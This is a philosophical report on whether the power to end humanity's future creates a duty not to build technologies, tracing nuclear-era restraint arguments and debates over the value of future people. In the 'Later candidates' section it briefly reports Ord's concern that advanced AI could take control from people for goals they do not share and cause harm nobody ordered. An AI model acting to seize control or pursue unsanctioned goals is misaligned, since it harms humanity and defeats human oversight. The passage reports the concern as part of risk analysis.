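# Does the power to destroy humanity's future create a duty not to build certain technologies?

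## The argument and where it came from

Since the first atomic bombs in 1945, scientists and philosophers have argued that people who can destroy humanity's future have a duty not to build certain technologies. Physicists first made this argument about nuclear weapons. Later writers extended it to engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence, and the philosopher Hans Jonas based a general ethics of technology on it. The answer depends on physics, military strategy and the behaviour of rival states as well as moral philosophy, so people who share the same moral views can still disagree about what to build.

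In this report, restraint means choosing not to develop a technology, or to delay or limit it, when one could go ahead. Relinquishment is restraint in which people permanently give up a technology or a line of research. Humanity's future means all the lives and achievements that could follow ours if humanity survives with its prospects intact. A duty is a moral requirement that ordinary advantages do not override, so it is stronger than a reason to be weighed against others.

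### The five premises

Few of the people who have defended restraint set their case out in steps. Laid out that way, the restraint argument runs as follows.

1. Some technologies give people the power to end humanity's future.
2. The loss of that future would be far worse than an ordinary disaster, even a disaster that killed a great many people.
3. A loss of this kind grounds a duty not to risk it, and not just a reason against risking it.
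4. The duty holds even when the probability of the loss is small or unknown.
5. Refraining from building the technology would lower the danger, at a cost that does not cancel the duty.

If all five are true, people who could build such a technology have a duty not to.

The best-known objections are all to premise 5. Defenders of progress deny that the loss is acceptable, because a society that stops building also gives up cures, wealth and protection against other dangers. Defenders of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain, say that refraining raises the danger. People who think discovery is inevitable say that refraining changes nothing, because someone else will build the technology. On any of these views, a person could accept premises 1 to 4 and still build the technology with a clear conscience. Premises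 2, 3 and 4 also have critics, mostly philosophers, some of whom doubt that people who never come to exist can lose anything.

### Researching, building, possessing and using

Not building a technology is only one of several things a duty might require. People research a technology when they find out how it would work, build it when they make a working example, possess it when they keep it available, and use it when they set it off or release it. A duty that applies at one stage does not automatically apply at the others.

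A country can build a weapon and still keep a duty not to use it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and did not use them. Getting from a duty not to use a weapon to a duty not to build it requires a further claim, for instance that whoever holds the weapon will sooner or later use it, or that building it drives rivals to build their own. Both claims are about how people behave, and both could be true of one technology and false of another.

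Viscount Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, made a version of the further claim in the House of Lords in November 1945. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, he thought it unsafe to allow every nation to make atomic bombs "or merely to have" them, because brutal dictators would keep turning up, even in countries that then looked peaceful. He saw no need to stop atomic research or industry because, he argued, nobody can make a bomb by mistake. He also wanted a trustee, either a body drawn from the United Nations or the United States alone, to keep a stock of bombs for reprisals. On this view only the trustee may possess the bomb, so the duty depends on who the agent is as well as on what the technology can do.

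### What people asked for in 1945 and 1955

The argument took shape at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic matters, concluded that the US should drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that when the news reached Chicago, the physicist James Franck and six colleagues formed their own committee. They finished their report on 11 June.

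Franck and colleagues asked the government to refrain from an unannounced attack on Japan and to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island. Most of their reasoning was practical. Secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists in Britain, France and Russia already knew the basic facts. Cornering the world's uranium would fail too, since Russia probably had its own deposits. A larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened rival into one. That left international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the trust it needed. They proposed rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it, with inspectors, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. The proposal is an early case of conditional restraint, which means refraining only if rivals do too, usually with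 some way of checking.

One passage of the report fits poorly with its reputation as a founding text of restraint. The committee wrote that if international control looked unlikely, the government should put off even the demonstration of the bomb, because rivals would then start later and the United States could use the time to build more bombs and extend its lead.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, made a more moral argument. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked the President not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, according to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*. In a covering letter of 4 July, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he explained that the text rested on "purely moral considerations" and left expediency aside. The weaker final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), signed by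 Szilard and 69 others, asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*.

The petition nonetheless contains the sentence closest to the restraint argument, which says that America's lead in atomic power "brings with it the obligation of restraint". The obligation comes from the power itself and requires no treaty or promise. But the signers were thinking of the sudden annihilation of cities, not the end of humanity, and they wanted restraint in using the bomb. Many of them had spent years building it, and they defended that work because, until Germany's defeat, they had feared an atomic attack that could only be answered with atomic weapons.

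The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after Hiroshima and learned of the Nagasaki bomb while writing it. He wrote that mankind must either perish or acquire "some slight degree of common sense", though the war he went on to describe would leave survivors. It would wipe out the great cities, the laboratories and the seats of government, and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages, without the skill to make more bombs. Russell wanted every state to hand its bombs, bomb factories and uranium to an international authority with the sole power to make bombs, but he expected neither the United States nor the Soviet Union to agree. He thought a second-best course was for the United States to use its temporary superiority to disarm every other country, if necessary through one or two short wars.

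Three months later Russell told the Lords that paper bans on using or making bombs were useless. He said nobody could enforce them and, according to Hansard, that a state seriously considering war would face a greater penalty for obeying than for cheating. This is an objection to premise 5, though Russell himself feared deeply for civilisation.

By the mid-1950s both superpowers had tested hydrogen weapons. Russell's BBC broadcast "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* dates to 23 December 1954, became the basis of a statement signed by eleven scientists and thinkers. They included Albert Einstein and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before its work was finished. That statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), cited here under Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of it, contains three of the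 five premises in nearly their modern form. The signers wrote that the continued existence of the human species was in doubt, which is premise 1. They distinguished the destruction of London, New York and Moscow, from which the world might recover in a few centuries, from the end of the human race, which is premise 2. They conceded that experts called the worst outcome possible rather than certain, but they thought the possibility was enough to act on, as premise 4 requires.

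The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to give up war. It supported an agreement to abolish hydrogen bombs, but only as a first step, because both sides would start making them again as soon as fighting began. That reasoning was aimed at people who trusted promises not to use the bomb, but it is an equally strong objection to a duty not to build it, since a country that has dismantled its bombs still knows how to make them.

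Franck's committee and Szilard's co-signers wanted limits on use, Russell wanted a monopoly, and the Manifesto's signers wanted an end to war. None of these founding texts simply calls for an end to building. Moral demands that a government not build a particular weapon came in 1949, with the dispute over the hydrogen bomb.

### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The bombs of 1945 could not have ended humanity, and the people who built them did not think they could. Franck's committee expected that within ten years a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would destroy about three square miles of a city. The committee's fallback, if diplomacy failed, was to scatter American industry and city-dwellers across the countryside. That is a sensible precaution against a terrible weapon, and it would be pointless against one that could kill everybody. (One larger fear had come up. Russell reported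 that scientists had worried, before any test, that an atomic explosion might destroy the whole planet. The tests removed it.)

Hydrogen bombs changed the claim. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb joins light nuclei, as the sun does, and releases far more energy. Joining them takes a temperature like the sun's, and Russell had already guessed in the House of Lords in 1945 that an atomic bomb could supply it. The Manifesto reported on good authority that a bomb could be built 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival, notes that six years after Hiroshima a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War.

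Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, dates the turning point in human history to the first atomic test. Ord writes that our power then reached the point where we might be able to destroy ourselves, and the threats from within humanity came to exceed those from nature. Winston Churchill put the break later. In a speech on 1 March 1955, he described an "immense gulf" between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and said the atomic bomb had not carried humanity beyond "manageable events" (International Churchill Society, 1955). Churchill's date is the better one for when people gained the power that premise 1 describes, because in 1945 one country had a handful of bombs, each able to wreck one city. Ord's date marks the start of the process that led to that power, and his own comparison with the hydrogen bomb shows how much of the process was still to come.

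In 1955 the feared cause of extinction was fallout. An American test at Bikini in the Pacific had dropped radioactive dust on Japanese fishermen far away, and the Manifesto's signers imagined the same dust settling over the whole earth. Fallout now looks less deadly than they feared. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026) includes the abstract of an October 2026 Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped to develop the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s. It puts deaths from fallout at about a tenth of those from the explosions. If premise 1 holds for nuclear weapons today, the main reason is that smoke from the fires could cause a nuclear winter.

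### The nuclear winter dispute

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and the largest fires would send soot high into the air. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it would absorb sunlight, making the ground below darker and colder. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, the cooling would begin within weeks of a war, reach both hemispheres and be deepest two to three years later. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

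Researchers measure the size of a nuclear war by the soot it would produce. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses 5 million tonnes for a regional war between India and Pakistan and 150 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia. The best-known figures for deaths come from Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who ran similar soot scenarios through models of climate, crops and fisheries (*Nature Food*, 2022). They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a severe war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger.

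The US Congress had by then asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The report set out plausible wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and listed what remains unknown. It did no modelling itself and gave no death toll, and its remit excluded fallout. Many older studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some had assumed that a country would fire everything it had, when about half is more likely. Researchers have poor data on how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires would make and how much of it rain would wash out. Each step adds uncertainty, so an estimate of deaths, which depends on all of them, is far less certain than the estimate for any single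 step.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would chill the whole planet. Their main disagreement is over whether that much smoke would rise so high. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly think it would. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly think the effects would be milder. Ross stresses that the weapons laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because a successful first strike would be of little use to a country that starved as a result. That interest is real, but Ross grants that the scientists on the other side were not politically neutral either, and neither side's motives are evidence of how high the smoke from a burning city would rise.

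Later work has not settled whether a large nuclear war would kill most people alive or a much smaller share. Toon's abstract puts deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions and says that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, approaching the population of the planet, though these later deaths are hard to predict. The ultraviolet study covers a smaller effect, damage to the ozone layer, and finds thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia even after a regional war. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

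### Mass death and the loss of the future

Premise 1 is about humanity's future, not the number of deaths, so even the highest of these estimates does not settle it. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe can therefore be extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a lasting lock-in to a terrible society. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages, however dreadful, if people eventually recover from them.

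The war that Russell described in August 1945 may not meet this standard, because farming villages can grow back into cities. The death of five billion people out of roughly eight does not meet it on its own either, since three billion would be left, about as many as were alive in 1960. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions would fare in global catastrophes, suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might come through a nuclear war better than the north and that many remote islands are unlikely targets. Such a war would end the human future only if the survivors then died out or never managed to rebuild.

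Ord thinks a nuclear war could end humanity's future, but that this is "far from certain". Ord puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 percent, and the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse from all causes in the twentieth century at about 1 percent. For both estimates to hold, a war in 1962 must have had at most a one in ten chance of causing extinction or unrecoverable collapse, or at most one in fifty if the chance of war was 50 percent. These estimates are one philosopher's judgments, not measurements. But even though Ord thinks the danger grave, they imply that a nuclear war would be much more likely to cause mass death without ending humanity than to end it.

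In October 2026 a Lancet Commission of 37 experts placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. Benton (2026) reported the finding under the headline *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. But the commission compared threats by the disability-adjusted life years, or healthy years lost to death and illness, that they would cause from 2025 to 2100. This measure gives no weight to people who would have lived after 2100, who make up most of humanity's future.

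For nuclear weapons, then, premise 1 holds only in a weaker form, that large thermonuclear arsenals give people a power that might end humanity's future. The argument therefore depends much more on premise 4, because the nuclear winter research would give little support to a duty that required a known and sizeable probability of that outcome.

The argument is about arsenals, so their size matters too. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear weapons, according to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, and the United States and Russia hold about 88 percent of them. Ord judges that a war with North Korea, which has less than 1 percent as many warheads as either, would be a terrible disaster but currently little threat to humanity's long-term potential. If that is right, the restraint argument applies most strongly to the two largest arsenals. It might allow small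 ones, and we would need other arguments to decide whether those are permissible.

### Later candidates

Nuclear weapons may not be the strongest case for premise 1. Ord puts the existential risk this century at about one in six, compared with one in a hundred last century, and thinks engineered organisms and advanced AI may be much more dangerous than nuclear war. An engineered disease could spread from person to person into places that no missile would target, which removes one of the main reasons for expecting survivors. Ord also worries that people could lose control to AI. Humans run the world because of their mental abilities, and machines that surpassed those abilities might run it instead, for ends that people do not share. Ord thinks humanity suffers from too little wisdom rather than too much technology, and will need technology to survive natural dangers such as asteroids, so Ord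 does not conclude that people should stop building.

Both candidates could also do harm without anyone deciding to use them. A nuclear bomb in a bunker normally does nothing until someone decides to fire it, which is why Maugham could leave research alone and worry about who held the bombs. Ord counts accidents during legitimate research among the dangers of biotechnology, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads whether or not anyone meant to release it. An AI system that can pursue goals by itself might likewise do harm that nobody ordered. A duty not to use such technologies comes too late, so if there is a duty at all, it has to apply to building them, or even to the research that comes before.

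## What would be lost if humanity had no future

Premise 2 is that losing humanity's future would be far worse than any ordinary disaster. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but philosophers disagree about whether it would bring any further loss and, if so, how large.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the best-known argument for a further loss at the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Jim Holt recounts in a review of Ord's book for The New York Review of Books that Parfit guessed most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the 99 percent war and extinction was "very much greater".

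With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99 percent of them would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Killing those 80 million as well would add only about 1 percent to the death toll, but it would also rule out all the descendants they could have had. The earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would have taken less than a second.

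Parfit thought that people with quite different values could accept this. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would mourn the happy lives that nobody would live. People who care more about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods, such as science, art and justice, would mourn the loss of achievements that probably still lie ahead. Parfit (2017) later added, in *On What Matters*, that our survival matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe. He thought some of our successors might create worlds that gave even the people who had suffered most a reason to be glad that the universe exists, though this would not justify their suffering.

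### Counting the lives

To see how the comparison works, suppose ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, so every century adds ten billion lives. Suppose too that if a war killed 99 percent of people, the survivors would recover quickly.

| How long humanity lasts | Future lives | Compared with 7.92 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six centuries | 60 billion | about 8 times as many |
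| A million years, typical for a species of mammal | 100 trillion | about 13,000 times as many |
| A billion years, roughly as long as the earth stays habitable | 100,000 trillion | about 13 million times as many |

If future lives count at all, Parfit is clearly right on the two longer assumptions. The six centuries come from Holt, who takes Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of catastrophe this century and assumes the risk stays the same in every later century. If the risk per century is *r*, humanity can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting the one in which the catastrophe comes, so a risk of one in six gives six centuries.

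Six centuries is short enough for the speed of recovery to matter. If the 80 million survivors increased by 1 percent a year, they would need about 480 years to reach ten billion, and humanity might well have died out by then. Allowing for that, the loss from the 99 percent war is about 37.5 billion lives, counting both the dead and the people who would have been born in a world at peace. Killing the last 80 million adds about 30.5 billion to the loss. On these assumptions the 99 percent war accounts for the larger share, as most people guess, so Parfit's ranking is wrong.

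The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the common view that high existential risk makes reducing it enormously valuable. He argues that if the risk stays high, the future is worth much less than that view assumes, because humanity will probably not be around for most of it. Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk after that. If the risk is one in six per century, we would gain a one in six chance of a future that lasts six centuries on average, which is worth one century. If it is one in a hundred, we would gain a one in a hundred chance of a hundred centuries, which is also worth one century. So however dangerous a technology is, restraint that makes only this century safer can save, on average, no more than about ten billion future lives, which is close to the number of people alive today.

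Relinquishment does better on this arithmetic because it lowers the risk for good. Holt calculates that permanently halving the risk, to one in twelve, would double humanity's expected future from six centuries to twelve.

Ord expects the risk to change, because he thinks that over the next few centuries humanity will either learn to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its potential. He puts the risk from natural dangers at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. If humanity learns to protect itself this century and only natural dangers remain afterwards, removing this century's risk would be worth a sixth of ten thousand centuries, or nearly 1,700 centuries. Almost all of the astronomical value in the argument therefore depends on the forecast that people will one day make themselves safe and stay safe, and nobody has much evidence for or against it.

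Holt also finds that this reasoning sets no limit on sacrifice. If people gave up every dangerous technology, foraged for food, and spent their time writing poems and proving theorems, the expected future would rise from six centuries to ten thousand. But the longer the expected future, the more each further cut in risk is worth, so people who reason this way can never sacrifice enough. Philosophers often treat unlimited demands as a sign that a moral theory is mistaken. Someone who accepts the theory can reply that the stakes may be high enough to justify such demands, but would still need another principle to determine where the duty stops.

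### The common world

Several writers have tried to explain the loss without counting people. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell asked readers to imagine two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet. In the other, a chemical sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the world slowly empties without anyone dying early. Schell wrote that "death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," and he called the end of the species a second death, separate from the deaths of all its members.

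Schell argues that extinction would destroy what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the common world: the institutions, cities, art and science that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. The common world lasts only as long as some people are alive. Schell also drew on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn.

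Schell's account explains why killing the last 1 percent would be a different kind of act from killing the first 99. It doesn't show how much worse it would be, because a war that left a few million scattered survivors would also wreck most of the common world. But the account has the advantage of not needing a very long future. Schell thought people would never again be safe from self-extinction, because they would always know how to build the weapons. That is close to the assumption of permanent risk that greatly weakens the argument from numbers.

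Schell called it a crime to prevent people not yet conceived from ever existing, but he admitted that he could not easily name the victim. Part of his answer was that the living lose something too, because their shared projects get their meaning from being part of a world that continues.

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012), a philosopher at New York University, uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would feel "profound dismay", a phrase he intends as an understatement. He thinks few would be indifferent because they would not be there to see it, and few would respond by adding up the good and bad consequences.

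Much of the dismay would be for loved ones who would die young. But Scheffler thinks that many people would also lose interest in what they were doing. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have reason to stop, because the cure may be decades away and, even if it came tomorrow, would help patients only briefly. The same goes for much science, political reform and building.

In a variation that Scheffler borrows from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but people become infertile and no more children are born. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quote James's description of the "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise" that follows, as people lose their taste even for food, sex and art. Scheffler concludes that we are less egoistic than we think, because much of what we value in our own lives depends on people we will never meet.

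Scheffler's argument rests on a guess about psychology, which he grants nobody can verify. People facing the end might find enough worthwhile things to do in the time left, and still be right to regret that nobody would come after them. The argument is also hard to apply to weapons, because a sudden war that killed everyone would leave nobody to suffer the malaise he predicts. Counting the loss in that case requires the further assumption that it is bad for people when their projects fail after their deaths. Many people do believe this, which is one reason they make wills.

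Scheffler's argument also covers only a limited period. Holt mentions the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. The joke works because an end that far away doesn't make homework any less worthwhile. If the future matters because our projects need it, we have reason to protect the next several generations, but much less reason to care whether humanity lasts one million years or ten million.

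Ord adds two reasons that do not depend on how many people are to come. The first is a debt to the past. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that if each generation had to learn everything afresh, nobody could make even a crude iron shovel. We cannot give anything back to the hundred billion people who came before us, but we can pass on what they gave us. The second reason concerns virtue. Ord thinks of humanity as a single agent with a character, and on this view a civilisation that gambles with everything is reckless, just as a person would be. The gamble is then wrong whatever the size of the stake, so the appeal to virtue supports a duty of caution more directly than it supports premise 2. The debt to the past does support premise 2, but it leaves open how many generations we must pass things on to before we have met it.

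### People who would never exist

The most direct objection to premise 2 is that people who never exist cannot lose anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would then be bad for the people it killed or bereaved, but the trillions of unborn people would not make it worse, because they would never exist to miss out on life. According to Holt, Ord took comfort in this thought when he was younger.

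A person-affecting view fits the way most people think about having children. A couple who could have had a happy child and chose not to have not wronged that child, because the child never exists. The view has more trouble with a couple who knowingly conceive a child who will live in constant agony, which most people think is wrong. If the misery of a possible child counts against creating it, a defender of the view has to explain why the happiness of a possible child does not count in favour.

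The non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, raises another difficulty. As the New Statesman (2020) explains, each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a short time later, someone else would have been born. Large policies change when people meet and when they have children. Suppose a country uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Its people live better for two centuries, and then life becomes much harder, though still worth living. No one alive by then would have existed if the country had conserved, so the policy has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

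Parfit concluded that the objection to such a policy must rest on a principle about how well people live, whoever they turn out to be, and not on harm to particular people. He thought that in the meantime philosophers should keep the problem from officials who make decisions about nuclear energy, because those officials would choose better if they went on believing that a risky policy would be against the interests of its distant victims.

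The non-identity problem damages person-affecting views, but it does not prove premise 2. Someone can hold that future people, if there are any, should have good lives, without holding that there should be future people. And anyone who counts each extra happy life as a gain faces what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller world in which everyone lives very well. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided this conclusion and solved the non-identity problem, but in 1984 he admitted he had not found one.

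In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a conclusion similar to that of the person-affecting view, but she starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count, because only actual people can object to a principle, and they can object only to what it does to them.

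On this account, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it comes about. A nuclear war would be gravely wrong. Schell's sterilising chemical would also be wrong, because people who wanted children would suffer, and so might everyone who watched the schools close. But if every couple on earth freely decided to have no children and lived out their lives contentedly, nobody would have a complaint. Many people will still feel that something is wrong in that case, but a contractualist can answer that this feeling is a kind of sadness, and that an outcome can be sad without being wrong.

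Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that the argument rests on an assumption about merely possible people. One way to resist this assumption is to argue that a life might be good for the person who lives it even if it is not *better* for that person than never existing, just as a gift can be good for someone who would not have missed it. If so, possible people may have some claim on us, though perhaps a weaker one than living people have.

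Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides the field into three groups. Those who hold equivalence views, such as Finneron-Burns, think extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Those who hold further-loss views, such as Parfit and Schell, think something more is lost. Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be good.

Few people will side with the pro-extinctionists, but premise 2 assumes that the future would be good. Scheffler points out that the end of humanity would also end torture, oppression and genocide, and that it is not immediately obvious whether the losses would outweigh these gains. Mogensen adds in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people who are sure that survival is good still need to know how good, since this affects how much they should give up to protect it. Handfield,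 who asks how our species ought to end, thinks the main reasons to delay extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, which would leave our descendants with a conflict between two duties. If he is right, the case for protecting humanity's future is strong now but may weaken later.

### Humanity as something to preserve

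Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, tries to keep the conviction that extinction would be a great loss without counting unborn people. Johann Frick, then at Princeton, argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for the happiness it contains. We treat great works of art and natural wonders this way when we preserve them and do not simply try to make more of them. Humanity consists of mortal people, so preserving it requires new generations. (Jonas also held that there must be a humanity, but made this a basic command of ethics.)

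Frick's position is compatible with the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is greedy, because it can cancel out things that clearly matter. Suppose a policy harms people alive now and also causes many extra people to exist. If the extra people make the outcome neither better nor worse, and no precise amount of good or harm tips the balance, we may be unable to say that the policy is bad overall, despite the harm. Extinction raises the same problem on the largest scale, because it would prevent all future people from existing. If humanity itself has value, we have a reason against extinction that does not depend on settling how extra people count.

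If humanity is valuable in the way a cathedral is, though, it is hard to see why losing it would be worse than billions of deaths. Most people would let a cathedral burn to save a handful of strangers. Frick's account therefore supports the claim that extinction involves a further loss, but it needs more argument to show that extinction is *far* worse than a war that kills nearly everyone. The account also depends on what counts as humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues that the word has no agreed meaning and that how we define it depends on what we value about human beings. Parfit was happy for "supra-humans" to carry on in our place, but someone who values our particular species might regard that future as an extinction.

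### Whose idea of a good future

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think this disagreement becomes harmful once researchers build one answer into the definition of existential risk. They trace the leading definitions to a "techno-utopian" outlook, which holds that the more happy lives there are the better, that people should be free to become something more than human, and that the far future should often take priority over the present. The numbers that come from this outlook are far larger than any in the table above. One estimate for the Earth's supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, is 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds per century.

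Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp say that few people share these values. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that being unrepresentative does not make a view false, but they worry that a small, well-funded group will decide which risks everyone else has to face.

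Their sharpest example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. If people permanently gave up a technology that humanity needed to reach maturity, they would cause the kind of disaster that premise 2 condemns. The premise would then support both building the technology and not building it.

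Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that obligations between generations and civilisational virtue give people with different moral theories reasons to care about it. They doubt that these reasons make the far future an overwhelming priority. Their criticism leaves premise 2 fairly secure for extinction, but the premise is much less secure for stagnation and some kinds of collapse, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the lost future would have been worth having. Some lasting tyrannies would be bad on almost any view, but these still have to be identified.

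### What present lives alone would support

People who think extinction would be bad only for those alive at the time, including holders of person-affecting views and contractualists like Finneron-Burns, can still support restraint, because extinction would kill everyone alive. Scheffler gives them another reason by arguing that living people care about the next few generations.

But the support is much weaker when the chance of disaster is small. If we count only people alive now, a one in a million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a new vaccine could easily save more people than that. If we count the lives in a million-year future, the expected loss is 100 million lives. Contractualists usually refuse to add up small claims in this way, but they face a similar result, since people accept a one in a million risk of death for ordinary conveniences. Bostrom has used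 a person-affecting view to argue for accepting some risk of catastrophe, because people alive now stand to gain so much from new technology.

When the danger is large, the case for restraint depends less on counting future people. Holt reports that Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. If those catastrophes killed everyone in a population the size of today's, the expected deaths would be about 800 million from AI and 270 million from pandemics. Anyone who believes figures like these has a very strong reason for restraint, even without considering people not yet born.

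The risk nuclear weapons pose to people alive now may matter more than the risk of extinction. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand, which comes to 8 million expected deaths even if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. A 1 percent chance of a war that starved five billion people comes to 50 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about the living therefore has most of the usual reasons to fear a large nuclear arsenal, whether or not the survivors would rebuild. But that person lacks premise 2's reason to treat the last 80 million deaths as worse than the 7.92 billion before them.

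## From a terrible loss to a duty: Jonas, Anders and Jaspers

Someone can accept that losing humanity's future would be the worst of all disasters and still deny that anyone has a duty not to risk it. Governments often weigh the risk of terrible losses against gains, as when they build a dam above a town. Premise 3 rules out treating the end of humanity as one more loss to weigh. Hans Jonas and Günther Anders argued for something like this premise more directly than anyone else. Karl Jaspers shared their alarm about the bomb, but he thought people might have to protect something else even at the risk of extinction.

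### Why Jonas wanted a new imperative

Jonas was born in Germany in 1903, studied under Martin Heidegger and left when Hitler came to power. His mother was murdered at Auschwitz, as Farrell (2010) recounts in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*. He first set out his case in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a lecture that begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at people who sail, plough and hunt, but their ploughs never wear out the earth and their nets never empty the sea. People could then hurt one another but could not damage the world they lived in, so ethics was almost entirely about how people treated one another. Rules such as "love thy neighbour as thyself" assume that both parties are alive at the same time. Nobody blamed a person for the distant effects of a well-meant, well-considered act.

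Jonas argues that modern technology has made this picture false. Its effects can cover the whole planet, last for centuries and be impossible to undo. They also accumulate. One fishing boat barely changes the sea, but decades of industrial fishing change it so much that the old lessons no longer apply for later crews. Our power to act has also outgrown our ability to predict the consequences. Jonas treats this ignorance as a reason for "responsible restraint", the next best thing to wisdom, whereas older moralists would have counted it as an excuse.

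Jonas then asks whether existing moral theory is adequate, and tests Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. This is a test of consistency, and there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity coming to an end, or in wanting happiness now even if it means nobody exists later. So Jonas proposes a new imperative. Its simplest form is, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another version requires the effects of our actions to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

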